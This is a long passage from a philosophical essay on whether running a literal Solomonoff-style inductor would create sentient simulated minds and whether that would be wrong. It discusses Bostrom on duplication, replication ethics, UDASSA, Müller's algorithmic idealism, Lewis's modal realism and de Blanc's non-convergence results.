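There are infinitely many different minds only if minds can be any size or live for any length of time. Suppose everything a person ever experiences always fits into a record of 10^20 bits. There are 2^(10^20) such records, so there can't be more different lives than that. One reader proposes a limit of this sort in the comments on *On infinite ethics*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2022). If anything that needs too much memory doesn't count as a person, only finitely many computations are people.

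The number of programs is still infinite, because idle code can lengthen any program. For example, a program that computes a mind can be given an extra instruction to read ten more bits and ignore them. Each of the 1,024 possible settings of those bits gives a different program that computes the same mind. Ignoring twenty bits gives about a million such programs, and the number of ignored bits has no limit. The total weight of these padded programs is finite, however, because the weights of all valid programs add up to at most 1.

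An inductor that restarts its programs, such as FAST, adds endless reruns. One that resumes them avoids the reruns but still runs every padded version of each program. Both designs therefore produce infinitely many runs, even if the number of different lives is finite.

### Duplication and unification

Whether all these runs add up to more suffering depends on whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state produce two experiences or one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) calls the two-experience view duplication and the one-experience view unification.

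Bostrom ties this dispute to the practical decision of whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If duplication is true, the copy adds a second severe pain, which is a strong reason not to make it, whereas if unification is true, the copy adds no pain.

Bostrom argues for duplication partly from the possibility that the universe is infinite. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we did. If unification were true, nobody could cause any new pain, because an identical pain would already exist. Unification would have a similar implication in a finite universe that contained a literal inductor. Once the inductor had computed some exact experience of being tortured, putting a person through the same experience would add no further pain, which is hard to believe.

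Unification would also undermine ordinary evidence. Measurements put the temperature of the radiation left over from the big bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, a few observers get 3.1 by mistake. We trust our reading because correct readings vastly outnumber mistaken ones. But if identical experiences count only once, each possible experience of reading 2.7 occurs once, as does each possible experience of reading 3.1, so correct readings no longer have a majority.

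Bostrom found only one explicit defender of unification, the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts until all the matter has changed ends. You never seem to move, yet your original brain ends up at the other end, so Zuboff concluded that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is at most a puzzle about which person is where, because at every stage there are two lumps of brain matter, and each can have its own experience.

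### When one circuit becomes two

If two separate computers produce two experiences, there should be some point at which one computer becomes two. Bostrom imagines a conscious mind running on a computer made of copper wires. We picture a line down the middle of each wire, slide a thin sheet of insulation in along it, and then pull the halves apart. Picturing the line changes nothing, and pulling the insulated halves apart only moves them, so the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something blocked the top half of a wire, current would flow around it through the bottom half. Afterwards, each half would keep computing from its own inputs.

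By this test, two padded programs with separate data compute two minds, because changing a number in one program's memory would not affect the other's next state.

We could also add the insulation gradually, one component at a time. The first few components would add little experience, because a single logic gate is too simple to have one. Once a large enough part of the circuit has been double for long enough, that part produces a second stretch of experience. In this case, we are uncertain only about how much of the mind's experience occurs twice.

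Counting minds is harder when a computer's parts are unreliable. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99 per cent of the time, and on one run every gate happens to get everything right. Now imagine computers with less and less reliable gates, ending with one whose gates produce pure noise. If that last computer goes through the right states, it does so by coincidence, so it doesn't carry out the program. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience vanishes at some exact level of reliability. He suggests that its quantity shrinks smoothly, so that a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind, and one split into two partly insulated halves might produce 1.78 minds. The person wouldn't feel anything fade. There would be less pain only in the sense that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

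It is hard to say what 0.85 of a mind is, and Bostrom allows that we might call such cases indeterminate. He also points out that rejecting duplication wouldn't remove the problem, since it also arises with a single unreliable computer.

### Whether a second copy matters as much

Someone could accept that a second run creates a second experience and still doubt that it makes things much better or worse. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) describes a dying 21-year-old, Alice, whose brain we have just enough time to scan. A computer can then give her a long and happy simulated life. The simulation is sealed off from the world and uses the same stored random numbers each time, so every run is identical. We can either run Alice's life N times or give one simulated life to each of N dying people.

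Copying one scan would probably be cheaper than making N scans, so anyone who values all the runs equally should choose to copy Alice. Kent finds this hard to accept. The weak form of his intuition, which he calls replication inferiority, is that N runs of Alice's life are worth less than N different lives. The strong form, replication futility, is that N runs of her life are worth no more than one.

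Extra goods usually matter less because people tire of them, as with an eleventh orange, but Alice can't tire of extra runs because no run remembers another. Kent relies more on the thought that, if he were given an added year of life, he would feel little extra gratitude on learning that it would be repeated exactly. Giving one person everything also seems unfair to the others, but that is an objection to how the lives are shared out and doesn't show that the extra runs are worthless.

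The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a related case, in which a machine destroys someone and builds two replicas who go on living. He denied that this was like dying, because "two does not equal zero". He mentioned that having two replicas would double the years to be lived, yet he concluded that this outcome was only about as good as ordinary survival. Kent reads Parfit as leaning towards replication futility, although Parfit never explained why the extra years should count for so little.

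*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, by the computer engineer Wei Dai, tests the same intuition with a gamble. In Dai's scenario, we live in a simulation running in 100 identical copies, and its owners are running out of money. They can keep one copy for certain, or take a bet with a 1 per cent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 per cent chance of losing everything. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, but Dai strongly prefers the certain copy. One commenter attributed this to ordinary caution about risk. Another replied that people are cautious with money because the first hundred dollars are worth more to them than the last, so the first commenter still had to explain why one copy would be worth more than each additional copy.

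These examples all involve lives worth living, but the objection to running the inductor is mainly about pain. A second copy of a good life may seem to add little because we value variety, or because we want humanity to continue and one copy is enough for that. Neither is a reason to think that a second copy of a torture adds little. To test whether copies of suffering also matter less, suppose everyone in the 100 simulations is miserable. Anyone who thinks extra copies add nothing should now prefer the bet, since it gives a 99 per cent chance of ending the misery, while someone who counts every copy should still be indifferent. Some people would take the bet. A commenter on Dai's post held that fifty tortured copies of one mind are "just redundant information". But the case for ignoring copies is weaker for pain than for pleasure.

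Replication futility would also have to cover more than exact copies. Kent supposes that in one run, one pixel of Alice's vision is briefly a slightly different shade. If an exact copy adds nothing, it would be odd for this near-copy to add the value of a whole life. He concludes that the lives of sufficiently similar people must together be worth little more than one of them. Applied to existing people, this conclusion could be used to dehumanise a group, and he suggests that any sensible measure of similarity should treat all present-day humans as too different from one another for it to apply.

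The inductor would run enormous numbers of near-copies. A life with a million moments at which one pixel could be either of two shades has 2^1,000,000 versions. Strict unification merges only exact duplicates, so all these versions would still count separately. Only a view that also discounts near-copies would greatly reduce the number of morally separate lives. Even then, at least one version of every sufficiently different kind of suffering would remain.

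### Copies and quantum branches

Anyone who ignores copies also has to consider the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. On this interpretation, an experiment with a two-thirds chance of result A and a one-third chance of B produces both, so it is unclear in what sense A is more likely.

One explanation divides the A branch into two equal parts, which differ only in something the experimenter hasn't noticed, such as the state of a distant particle. The experimenter then sees A in two of three equal branches. But the experimenters in those two branches have identical experiences. If identical experiences count once, there is one experience of A and one of B, and the explanation fails.

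This is a real tension, but it doesn't refute unification. Many-worlds theory gives each branch a size and derives probability from those sizes, not from the number of copies. A supporter of unification could therefore say that an experience occurs once but counts for more when its branches are larger. That would give up the idea that all experiences count equally and raise the question of what else might give an experience a size.

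### Uncountably many minds on one computer

The online post *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value* derives an absurd conclusion from counting minds naively. It describes a hypervisor, which is a program that manages virtual machines, or computers simulated in software. This hypervisor has a virtual machine for every real number, more than any list could contain.

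The hypervisor does this by using one real machine to stand for a whole interval. If a user starts all the machines from 0 to 10, it starts only one. If the user later sends a command only to the machines from 0 to 5, it copies that machine and assigns one copy to each half. The real computer never runs more machines than there are intervals in use. If the user loads a happy mind onto the interval from 0 to 10, the hypervisor reports uncountably many happy minds. It can also give them different names, so a user who queries machine 3.14 sees "Charlie" and a user who queries machine 1.41 sees "Peter".

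The author concludes that we can't combine utilitarianism with moral concern for digital minds. A commenter objected that a computable hypervisor can't run uncountably many different machines, and that an interval contains only one. The author agreed that this is true of the hypervisor's internal workings, but thought it arbitrary to count minds at that level rather than at the level of the computer's user interface above it or its transistors below it.

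The choice seems less arbitrary if we look at the physical process. The hypervisor has only one set of physical regions for the whole interval, so on Chalmers's account it computes one mind. The names Charlie and Peter aren't evidence of a second mind, because the hypervisor adds them to the screen after the mind has answered, and nobody inside the simulation has either name.

The author's best reply is that machine 3.14 would respond independently to a separate command. That ability resembles the idle machinery on Maudlin's Olympia. Until the command arrives, the second copy doesn't exist. Someone who thinks unused machinery can affect experience may have to take the hypervisor's count more seriously, which is another reason to prefer Maudlin's requirement that the relevant parts be active.

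An inductor could do the same. When it recognised that several padded programs computed the same thing, it could run that computation once and add up their weights. Its forecasts would stay the same, but it would compute fewer minds. So the number of minds an inductor creates depends on the runs it physically carries out, not just on the list of programs. It couldn't remove every duplicate, however, because no algorithm can recognise every pair of programs that compute the same thing.

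### Weighting minds by simplicity

Some people have proposed avoiding infinite numbers by giving experiences different weights. The best-known version is UDASSA, which Wei Dai devised in the 1990s. The name combines "universal distribution", another term for a prior like M, with "absolute self-selection assumption". It began as a theory of which experience you should expect to be having. Each experience gets a weight equal to the chance that a universal machine, fed random bits, would print a description of it. The shortest program that prints this description might compute a world and then pick out one observer in it. If specifying the world takes 128 bits and locating the observer takes 60, that program contributes 2^−188 to the experience's weight. Every other program that prints the same description adds its own contribution.

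The proposal becomes a moral one if we also care about each experience in proportion to its weight. It then offers an answer to the puzzle about splitting wires. Suppose the computer simulating a person is two atoms thick, and addresses pick out layers of atoms. The experience has two equally short addresses, one for each layer. Separating the layers leaves both addresses in place, so the total weight doesn't change and we don't need to find the exact moment when one mind becomes two.

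That answer has the strange consequence that moving the person to a computer one atom thick would halve the weight of everything they felt, although they wouldn't notice any change. It also implies that the move would be as bad as a 50 per cent chance of shutting them down. The answer assumes that the shortest programs find people by searching through layers of atoms. A program that searched for whole computers would give no extra weight to thick ones, and nobody knows which kind of program is shorter.

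Carlsmith discusses a moral version under the name "simplicity weighted utilitarianism". In an endless row of numbered rooms with one person in each, the first room might get a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so the weights add up to 1. (Carlsmith's own weights shrink more slowly and add up to infinity, but the objections apply to either set.) If everyone's happiness is 1, the weighted total is 1, and we can compare infinite worlds by ordinary arithmetic.

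The first objection is that happiness can grow as fast as the weights shrink. If the person in room n has a happiness of 2^n, each room contributes 1 and the total is infinite again. Defenders can reply that a single moment of experience can't contain unlimited pleasure, but Carlsmith thinks this reply avoids the example.

The weights also lead to bad conclusions about finite numbers of people. Moving someone happy from the fourth room to the first makes their happiness count eight times as much, though they gain nothing. And if the people in the first two rooms are happy while everyone else suffers equally intensely, the happy pair contribute 3/4 and the infinitely many who suffer contribute only −1/4. This seems a decisive objection to these weights. Weights that shrink more slowly would require more happy people at the front, but a finite number of them would still outweigh the suffering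 of infinitely many.

A commenter on *On infinite ethics* defended the idea with a coin that you flip until it comes up tails. You can choose to suffer either if there are more than 100 flips or if there are fewer. The first choice is clearly better because the chance of more than 100 flips is only 2^−100, even though infinitely many outcomes have more than 100 flips and only 99 have fewer. Counting outcomes would mislead us, so perhaps counting people does too. The commenter added that we already have to decide where one person ends and another begins before we can count them. This second point is a good one, as the partly insulated circuits show. But only one of the coin's possible outcomes happens, whereas everybody in the row of rooms exists.

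### A 100-bit program and a 110-bit program

To see whether program weights measure anything about experience, suppose a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program each compute the same toothache, which ends at step 2^40 (about a trillion) in both. The shorter program has 1,024 times the weight. Under FAST, it also gets 1,024 times as many steps in every phase that includes both.

| | 100-bit program | 110-bit program |
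|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2^−100 | 2^−110 |
| Steps in phase 150 | 2^50 | 2^40 |
| First phase to complete the toothache | 140 | 150 |
| Completed toothaches after phase 150 | 11 | 1 |
| Completed toothaches after phase 1,000 | 861 | 851 |
| Completed toothaches after phase 1,000,000 | 999,861 | 999,851 |

The shorter program starts ten phases earlier and continues to have produced ten more toothaches than the longer one. After a million phases the two toothache counts are almost equal, but the programs' weights still differ by a factor of 1,024. If the inductor resumes its programs instead of restarting them, each toothache happens once.

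The shorter program does get far more steps, and it uses the extra ones to compute whatever comes after the toothache. If its world keeps producing people, it will have computed more lives than the longer program by the end of any given phase. But the longer program reaches the same point ten phases later, so with unlimited time both complete every finite stretch of experience in their worlds. The shorter program's lead also depends on the schedule. The equal schedule approaches the same M, yet gives both programs the same number of steps from stage 110 onwards.

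Weight matters more for a machine that someone will switch off. Ten more phases take about 1,024 times as much computation, and a machine that stopped after phase 145 would have computed the shorter program's toothache six times without reaching the longer program's. The person in the longer program matters less to our decision only because they are less likely to exist.

Bostrom's idea of fractional minds doesn't support the weights either. His fractions depend on how reliable the hardware is, and the same hardware runs both programs. If it produces 0.85 of a mind when running one, it also produces 0.85 of a mind when running the other.

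The discount would be right for a machine that runs a single program written by coin tosses and then stops. The chance of getting the 100-bit program is 2^−100 and that of the 110-bit program is 2^−110, so the expected number of toothaches from each is proportional to its weight. But a literal inductor is certain to run both programs. The weights in its forecasts express how likely each program is to be the source of the data, and a program that is almost certainly not the source can still compute a toothache in full.

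Someone could still decide, as a basic moral principle, to care about experiences in proportion to their weights. They would then have to accept that the choice of universal machine affects how much a person's pain matters. If a builder redesigned the machine so that the 110-bit program took only one bit, the toothache in that program would go from counting about a thousandth as much as the other to counting at least 2^99 times as much, even though neither sufferer would feel any difference.

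## Do the simulated minds exist whether or not anyone runs them?

Even if every mind the inductor computed were sentient, running the inductor might not create any of them. Viliam Bur raised this possibility in a reply to Altair's post on computation hazards. A simulation might be like a copy, in which case running it adds suffering, or like a window, which only shows suffering that exists anyway.

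Bur then raised some awkward cases. Does running the same simulation twice double the suffering? Is there suffering in a file that only stores the simulation's data, or in a program that someone writes down but never runs?

Someone who thinks of simulation as copying can answer each case differently. On Chalmers's account, a second run is a second computation, a stored file computes nothing, and an unused program only describes a computation. On the window view, none of the three adds any suffering. That view is simpler, but its defenders must explain where the simulated people exist if no computer ever runs their program.

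### Worlds that exist as mathematics

The physicist Max Tegmark holds that our universe is a mathematical structure, a set of abstract objects with relations between them, and that every other mathematical structure exists just as ours does. The whole numbers form a very simple structure. The history of a Game of Life grid is also a structure, though a more complicated one, because the rule and the starting pattern fix the state of every cell at every step. On this view, if some starting pattern leads to a creature with a toothache, the toothache occurs in that structure, and a computer that runs the grid only lets us look at it.

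Tegmark assumes that there is a reality independent of human beings. A complete description of it would have to avoid every concept that depends on human experience, and he thinks only mathematics would be left. He concludes that the universe is the structure that this mathematics describes. But a perfect description of a storm might still differ from a storm, and even if our universe is a mathematical structure, it doesn't follow that all other mathematical structures exist too.

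Tegmark applied the idea to simulations in a 2008 paper, *The Mathematical Universe*. A description of an entire universe might be short enough to fit on a memory stick, and he found it absurd that the stick's existence should affect whether that universe is real. His view would answer Bur's question about programs that nobody runs.

Schmidhuber's computed universes give the window view less support, because they exist as a result of the Great Programmer's computer running their programs. Whoever started that computer could hardly be said to have only revealed lives that already existed. An inductor built later, inside one of the universes, would compute lives that the first computer also computes. It would add nothing only if identical experiences count once, which is the unification view that Bostrom rejects.

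### Müller's observer states

A much more detailed theory uses Solomonoff's own mathematics. In *Law without law* (2019), the physicist Markus Müller begins with the question "What will I see next?" Physicists normally answer it by locating you in the world and working out how the world around you will change. But suppose engineers scan your brain while you sleep and run several simulated copies. Physicists can predict what your body and each computer will do, but physics gives no probability that you will wake up as one of the copies. Müller therefore starts from the observer and does not assume an external world.

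An observer state is a finite string of bits that records all of an observer's present observations and memories, including unconscious ones. For a human, we can roughly imagine it as a brain scan that captures all the relevant detail. But every finite string counts as an observer state, and most have nothing to do with humans or animals.

An observer in state x next moves to either x0 or x1. The chance that the new bit is b is M(xb)/M(x), rescaled so that the two chances add up to 1. Solomonoff induction uses this formula to define what a predictor should expect, but Müller treats it as a law of nature that fixes the real chances of what happens next. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of falling, although it is too simple to expect anything.

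The theory doesn't assume a physical world, but Müller proves that something like one appears. Regularities that have held in an observer's record for long enough tend to continue, because M gives higher probability to continuations that short programs print. In the long run, and under some technical conditions, the chances of what the observer records next approach those of a single computable process with simple laws, which the observer can treat as the external world. This process starts in a simple state and grows more complicated, which Müller compares to our universe since the Big Bang. The theory predicts a good deal about long records but very little about short ones, because only predictions that hold for every choice of universal machine count.

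### Probabilistic zombies

Other people now need an explanation. In Müller's example, a guinea pig called Alice meets another called Bob. The laws of Alice's world give the chances of what she will see happen to Bob, while Bob's own observer state gives the chances of what he will experience. We usually assume that the two sets of chances agree. Müller proves that they converge as Bob's record grows, provided that Bob survives and never forgets anything.

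While Bob's record is short, what Alice will probably see happen to him can be very different from what he will probably experience. Suppose his record is ten 0s, and a ten-bit program prints 0 forever. A 1,000-bit program computes Alice's world, finds Bob in it and prints ten 0s and then a 1, which stands for a blow to the head. Both programs fit the record so far, but the shorter one has 2^990 times the weight. If we ignore all other programs, Alice is certain to see Bob hit, but Bob has almost no chance of feeling the blow.

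Müller calls such a Bob a probabilistic zombie. Roughly, Bob is one if his state takes far fewer bits to describe than the laws of Alice's world and his location in it. An adult human would normally be far from meeting this condition. If a brain holds a petabyte of data, as in Yudkowsky's example, it would contain more than enough evidence to identify a world whose laws take a few kilobytes, unless the brain's location took an extraordinary number of bits to describe.

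The word "zombie" suggests someone with no inner life, which isn't what Müller means. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026), he changed the term to "changeling", after the infant that a demon swaps for a mother's own child in folklore. His example is Charlie, who lives in a simulation that has so far run undisturbed. Someone then puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. Nothing in Charlie's record makes this likely, so she will probably go on experiencing a world without the rabbit, even though the Charlie on the screen stares at it in astonishment. If Charlie was conscious, Müller sees no reason to doubt that the astonished one, who remembers Charlie's past as her own, is conscious too.

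### Closed and open simulations

In *Law without law*, Müller discusses mindcrime, quoting a warning that an AI confined to answering questions might simulate trillions of people and kill them all when it finished. He replies that observer states are abstract patterns, which nobody can create or destroy, so starting a simulation creates no observers and shutting it down kills none.

This leaves open whether torturing a simulated mind makes it more likely that someone suffers. Suppose a simulated Alice is happily eating cabbage, and the simulation is about to put her through a painful medical procedure. Müller judges the simulation by the chance, given her present state, that she will go on to feel the pain. In his view, running it is acceptable if that chance is low because she is a zombie, or if the chance is high but would have been just as high with the computer switched off.

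Müller argues that a closed simulation, which takes in no outside information after it starts except perhaps random bits, always meets one of these conditions. At first Alice's state is so simple that she is a zombie. Later her real chance of pain comes to match what the simulation shows, but the simulation doesn't cause this, because the sum M already includes the program for her world, with the same weight whether or not anyone runs it. A closed simulation therefore "merely displays" its world. He compares it to a war documentary, which has no effect on the soldiers in it.

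A literal inductor is about as closed as a simulation could be, because its programs receive no input from outside. The incoming data only determine which programs it keeps. If Müller is right, the inductor could compute every famine in every computable history without adding to anyone's suffering. Deleting a program wouldn't kill its inhabitants either, so Kaye's charge of murder would fail.

*Algorithmic Idealism* describes a closed simulation as more like a "movie" than a "zoo". Shutting it down does have a minute effect, because one possible explanation of Charlie's record is that our world contains a computer simulating hers, and switching off the computer removes that explanation. Suppose, for illustration, that the program for Charlie's world and her location in it takes 200 bits, while reaching her through the computer in our world takes 600. The second route then contributes 2^−400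 as much as the first, which is less than one part in 10^120.

In an open simulation, information keeps coming in from outside. If programmers regularly intervene, or talk to Alice, her record fills up with traces of our world. Eventually the best explanation of her record has to include us, and our decisions help determine what she is likely to experience next. Müller accepts that torturing her would then be a real mindcrime. He treats a living guinea pig as a special case of an open simulation, one that runs on a brain, so cruelty to animals and people is still wrong under his theory. He expects a gradual transition between the two kinds of simulation, and thinks a small amount of intervention might do no harm. He advises against talking to a simulated person, but says to "be nice" if you do.

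### Doubts about the theory

Nobody can directly check what a simulated observer experiences next, so evidence for the theory has to come from elsewhere. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024), an earlier version of Müller's later paper, sets three conditions for success. The theory must agree with physics in standard situations, explain facts that physics assumes, such as the apparent simplicity of nature's laws, and make concrete predictions about exotic cases like simulation. The theory has made some progress on the second condition, but the proofs are for a model in which observers never forget anything, which Müller regards as provisional.

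The first version of Sienicki's *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) sometimes treated Müller's proposed solutions as established results. A revision of August 2026 corrects this by separating what Müller has proved in that model from what he hopes will hold more generally. The claim that inhabitants survive a shutdown belongs to the second group. Sienicki also cautions that no moral conclusion follows from the theory alone, because a law about which states are likely to come next doesn't determine who has moral status or what is good for them. Even if a simulation's inhabitants might, in some sense, continue after it ends, we would need further premises about consciousness, welfare and identity to conclude that ending it is harmless.

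Müller's argument about torture also assumes that only the chance of torture facing someone in Alice's present state matters. His own example makes this questionable. If the pink rabbit were a torturer, Charlie would probably never meet it, but the changeling on the computer would. She would be conscious if Charlie was, she would remember Charlie's life, and she would be in agony. Müller could answer that her state exists mathematically in any case. But if we object to suffering no matter who feels it, it is hard to see why hers should matter less because it was improbable.

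A related problem is who the chances belong to. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen presents Müller with a dilemma. If there are lasting selves that move from state to state, rather like souls, then a relative's self could move to an improbable state and leave you talking to a body without a self. The alternative is that a self is only a bundle of connected states, as Parfit thought. McQueen argues that continuity in space and time holds such bundles together, and that Müller's abstract states lack it. These states include one in which you read the next sentence, one in which you go back to the first sentence, and one in which you throw the paper away.

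Müller answers that his theory has no fundamental notion of a self and doesn't need one, since it can make predictions without it, much as quantum theory does while leaving some questions open. That may be enough for prediction, but not for the argument about torture, which is that running the simulation leaves Alice's chance of suffering unchanged. This is much less reassuring if there is no fact about which later states are Alice's.

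### If everything exists anyway

Another problem with the window view is that it may excuse us from relieving ordinary suffering. If every possible toothache exists whatever we do, treating one seems as pointless as switching off the inductor.

Philosophers have argued about this problem in connection with David Lewis's modal realism. Lewis believed that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. In his view, other worlds are as real and solid as ours, but nothing can pass from one world to another. When we call our world "actual", we are only saying which one we are in, as we do when we call a place "here".

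In 1974 Robert Adams asked what would be wrong with causing an evil on this view, since it would occur in some other world if it didn't occur in ours. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis granted that nothing we do can change the total amount of good and evil across all the worlds. But he thought this was a problem only for someone who aims to improve that total, and he considered such an ethics a philosophers' invention, far from common sense. Ordinary morality, in his view, is about how we treat the people around us and about not doing evil ourselves.

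Mark Heller took up the objection again in *The Immorality of Modal Realism* (2003). Under modal realism, if you pull a child out of a pond, other children just like her still drown in other worlds, and the total number of drownings is no smaller. Lewis's appeal to our own world can then look arbitrary. We don't usually think that a child matters less because she is far away, and it isn't clear why she should matter less because she is in a different world.

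Lewis reasonably answers that the children in other worlds may matter just as much, but we can't do anything for them. The child in the pond is a different individual from every child who resembles her, so pulling her out benefits her even if it leaves the total across all worlds unchanged.

This answer preserves ordinary morality, but it doesn't justify running the inductor. The inductor's computer is in our world, and somebody here switches it on. If functionalism is true, the people it computes are conscious because of what happens in that computer. Lewis counted things as parts of one world if they are related in space and time, so these people would belong to our world as much as the child in the pond does. The existence of similar people elsewhere would no more excuse torturing the simulated people than it would excuse letting the child drown.

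A simulation is therefore a window onto a world that exists anyway only if the mind on the computer and the mind in the mathematical world are the same mind, with a single experience. This extends unification to all of mathematics, so Bostrom's objection that nobody could cause any new pain would apply even in a finite universe with no inductor.

Müller's distinction between open and closed simulations is the most promising attempt to stop the excuse from spreading. But M is a fixed function, so the chance that Alice goes from one state to another is a mathematical fact in both kinds of simulation, and it is unclear how our choices could affect it. Müller says that we should treat our actions as free for practical purposes. We could develop this by supposing that our decisions settle what the program for our world prints. They would then affect anyone whose record that program explains, including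 our neighbours and the inhabitants of an open simulation, but not those of a closed one. This seems consistent, but it requires us to treat some mathematical facts as up to us.

The distinction also excuses some things that look clearly wrong. According to *Algorithmic Idealism*, a birth, like the start of a simulation, doesn't create a conscious being who would otherwise not exist. It lets us share a world with one. Someone could fill a sealed tank with simple chemicals and leave it alone until, after millions of years, it contains animals in constant pain. If the chemistry in the tank is the best explanation of the animals' records, the tank is a closed simulation made of real matter. The distinction would then make building it as innocent as showing a documentary, though most of us would surely blame the builder.

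This excuse doesn't cover ordinary children, because their bodies and memories are full of evidence about the rest of our world. It might not cover a simulation that started from a scan of a living person either. The excuse is strongest for self-contained worlds generated by short programs, which are the inhabited worlds an inductor would reach first. Anyone who blames the builder of the tank therefore has a reason to blame whoever runs the inductor.

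The same reasoning would remove the benefit of creating happy lives. A parent who accepted it could not think of having a child as giving someone a life. Müller himself questions the case for settling the galaxy so that more conscious beings can exist, because he thinks it assumes that only one of the possible worlds is real.

The window view could still be true, so someone unsure about it should expect fewer new victims, but only slightly fewer if they think it unlikely. In the earlier example, a person unsure about functionalism expected 300 million conscious people from a billion computed ones. If that person also gave the window view a 10 per cent chance of being right about all of them, they would still expect running the inductor to add 270 million conscious people.

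## Would running it be wrong?

Suppose running a literal inductor would create new sentient beings. Whether running it would be wrong then depends on how good or bad their lives would be, and on whether the good lives could make up for the bad ones.

### Would the lives be good or bad?

In the comments on Altair's post about computation hazards, DanielLC suggested that happy and suffering minds might roughly balance, but gwern doubted it. A similar disagreement came up in an online discussion of AIXI. One participant thought AIXI might torture some conscious beings but give others unimaginable bliss. The participant argued that because our values don't guide AIXI's computations, their total value is unlikely to be near the best or worst possible, and saw no reason to expect more bad than good.

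A process that isn't directed at happiness or misery could still produce much more of one than the other, though it is unlikely to produce the extreme of either. Hailstorms, for example, aren't directed at farmers, yet they do farmers much more harm than good, because a crop needs many things to go right. Another participant similarly argued that a universe can frustrate its inhabitants' wants in far more ways than it can satisfy them. However, natural selection probably wouldn't produce creatures that wanted many physically impossible things, and a species that gained control of its surroundings might keep them pleasant for a very long time.

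Natural selection also gives a reason for pessimism. A fish may lay thousands of eggs, and in a stable population only about two of the young survive to breed. If the others are sentient, most lives in such a species are short and end badly.

We can't infer much about how a mind feels from the task it performs. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), one speaker imagines an AI that divides a physics problem among competing research teams. It could motivate them with a little pleasure at each discovery, or with a little relief from constant discomfort, which the speaker calls "gradients of agony". Both designs might get about the same work done. A literal inductor would run both, so it couldn't choose the kinder one as an engineer could.

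A machine that is eventually switched off computes only finitely many lives, so their happiness and suffering have a definite total, if both can be measured on one scale. Nobody knows whether that total would be positive. There is some reason for doubt, because the first inhabitants would probably be simple creatures in simple worlds that nobody had yet improved.

### Totals that depend on the order of counting

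If the machine never stops, the lives it computes may have no total value. Suppose each good life counts as +1 and each bad life as −1, and the inductor computes infinitely many of each. (Padding alone would guarantee this if every run counts separately.) The running total then depends on the order in which we count the lives.

| Order of counting | Running total | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
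| Good, bad, good, bad… | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0… | Alternates for ever |
| Good, good, bad, good, good, bad… | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2… | Rises without limit |
| Bad, bad, good, bad, bad, good… | −1, −2, −1, −2, −3, −2… | Falls without limit |

All three rows count the same lives. In the second row, the millionth bad life is three-millionth in the list, but we still reach it.

Order matters only because the good lives and the bad lives would each add up to infinity. If there were infinitely many bad lives and only a million good ones, the total would fall without limit in any order. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines God choosing between creating an infinite heaven and an infinite hell, and points out that we wouldn't tell God to flip a coin. So we can sometimes judge outcomes that contain infinitely many lives, but we may not be able to when infinitely many are good and infinitely many are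 bad.

If we counted the lives in the order the machine finishes them, a builder could make the machine good or bad by changing its schedule. The weighted and equal schedules finish the same lives in different orders, but switching between them would change nothing that anyone in the programs felt.

Taking an average doesn't avoid the problem. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) notes that an average over an infinite population makes sense only if we can say how frequent each level of welfare is. The long-run frequency of good lives is one-half in the first row of the table and two-thirds in the second. Averaging does help if the machine runs for a limited time in an infinite universe. An average utilitarian can then count each new life as an improvement if it is better than the average life elsewhere, and as a loss if it is worse. This still requires an average for the rest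 of the universe, and it has the unpleasant result that creating miserable people is an improvement if everyone else is even more miserable.

If we limit how large a life can be and count exact copies only once, the list of lives is finite and their total value is definite. We would then have to work out whether the good lives outweigh the bad ones, which nobody knows how to do.

### Populations that outgrow the weights

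Multiplying each program's lives by its weight, 2^(−ℓ), does not guarantee a finite total, even though the weights add up to at most 1, because a short program can contain a very large population. Suppose a program for one happy life takes 200 bits, and another 50 bits are enough to repeat it 2^1,000 times with a small difference each time. The 250-bit program has a weight of 2^−250, so its inhabitants contribute 2^750 to the total. A similar program for a miserable life contributes −2^750.

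These contributions don't shrink toward zero as programs get longer. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) proves a theorem that shows why. The theorem concerns an agent who is about to try an action and doesn't know which computable rule determines the result. The agent gives every rule that fits the data some probability, multiplies it by the utility of the result the rule predicts, and adds up the products. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, the sum doesn't converge.

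The proof uses a relative of the busy beaver numbers. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs gives as the result of the action. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many values of n. For each of these values of B(n), a slightly more complicated rule fits all the data so far and predicts a result whose utility is at least that large in absolute value. The rules' probabilities have a computable lower bound, so they shrink too slowly to offset the growing utilities. Infinitely many terms in the sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum can't converge in any order.

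The theorem is about an agent who thinks one of the rules is true, whereas an inductor runs all its programs. But the arithmetic is much the same if we replace utility with the number of good lives in a program's world minus the number of bad ones. Given a program that prints a huge number, slightly longer programs can compute that many happy people or that many miserable ones. The weighted sum then has infinitely many large positive terms and infinitely many large negative ones.

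*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly, as AIXI does, and lists some ways to avoid the problem. The simplest is to put a limit on utility. If we applied this to populations, torturing another trillion people in a program that already contained enough victims would make almost no difference. We could also leave some programs out of the sum, but the inductor would still run them, and any pain in them would remain. Some uncomputable utility functions also avoid the problem, such as one that values a sequence of observations by the length of the shortest program that prints it. There is no reason to think that the value of people's lives works like this.

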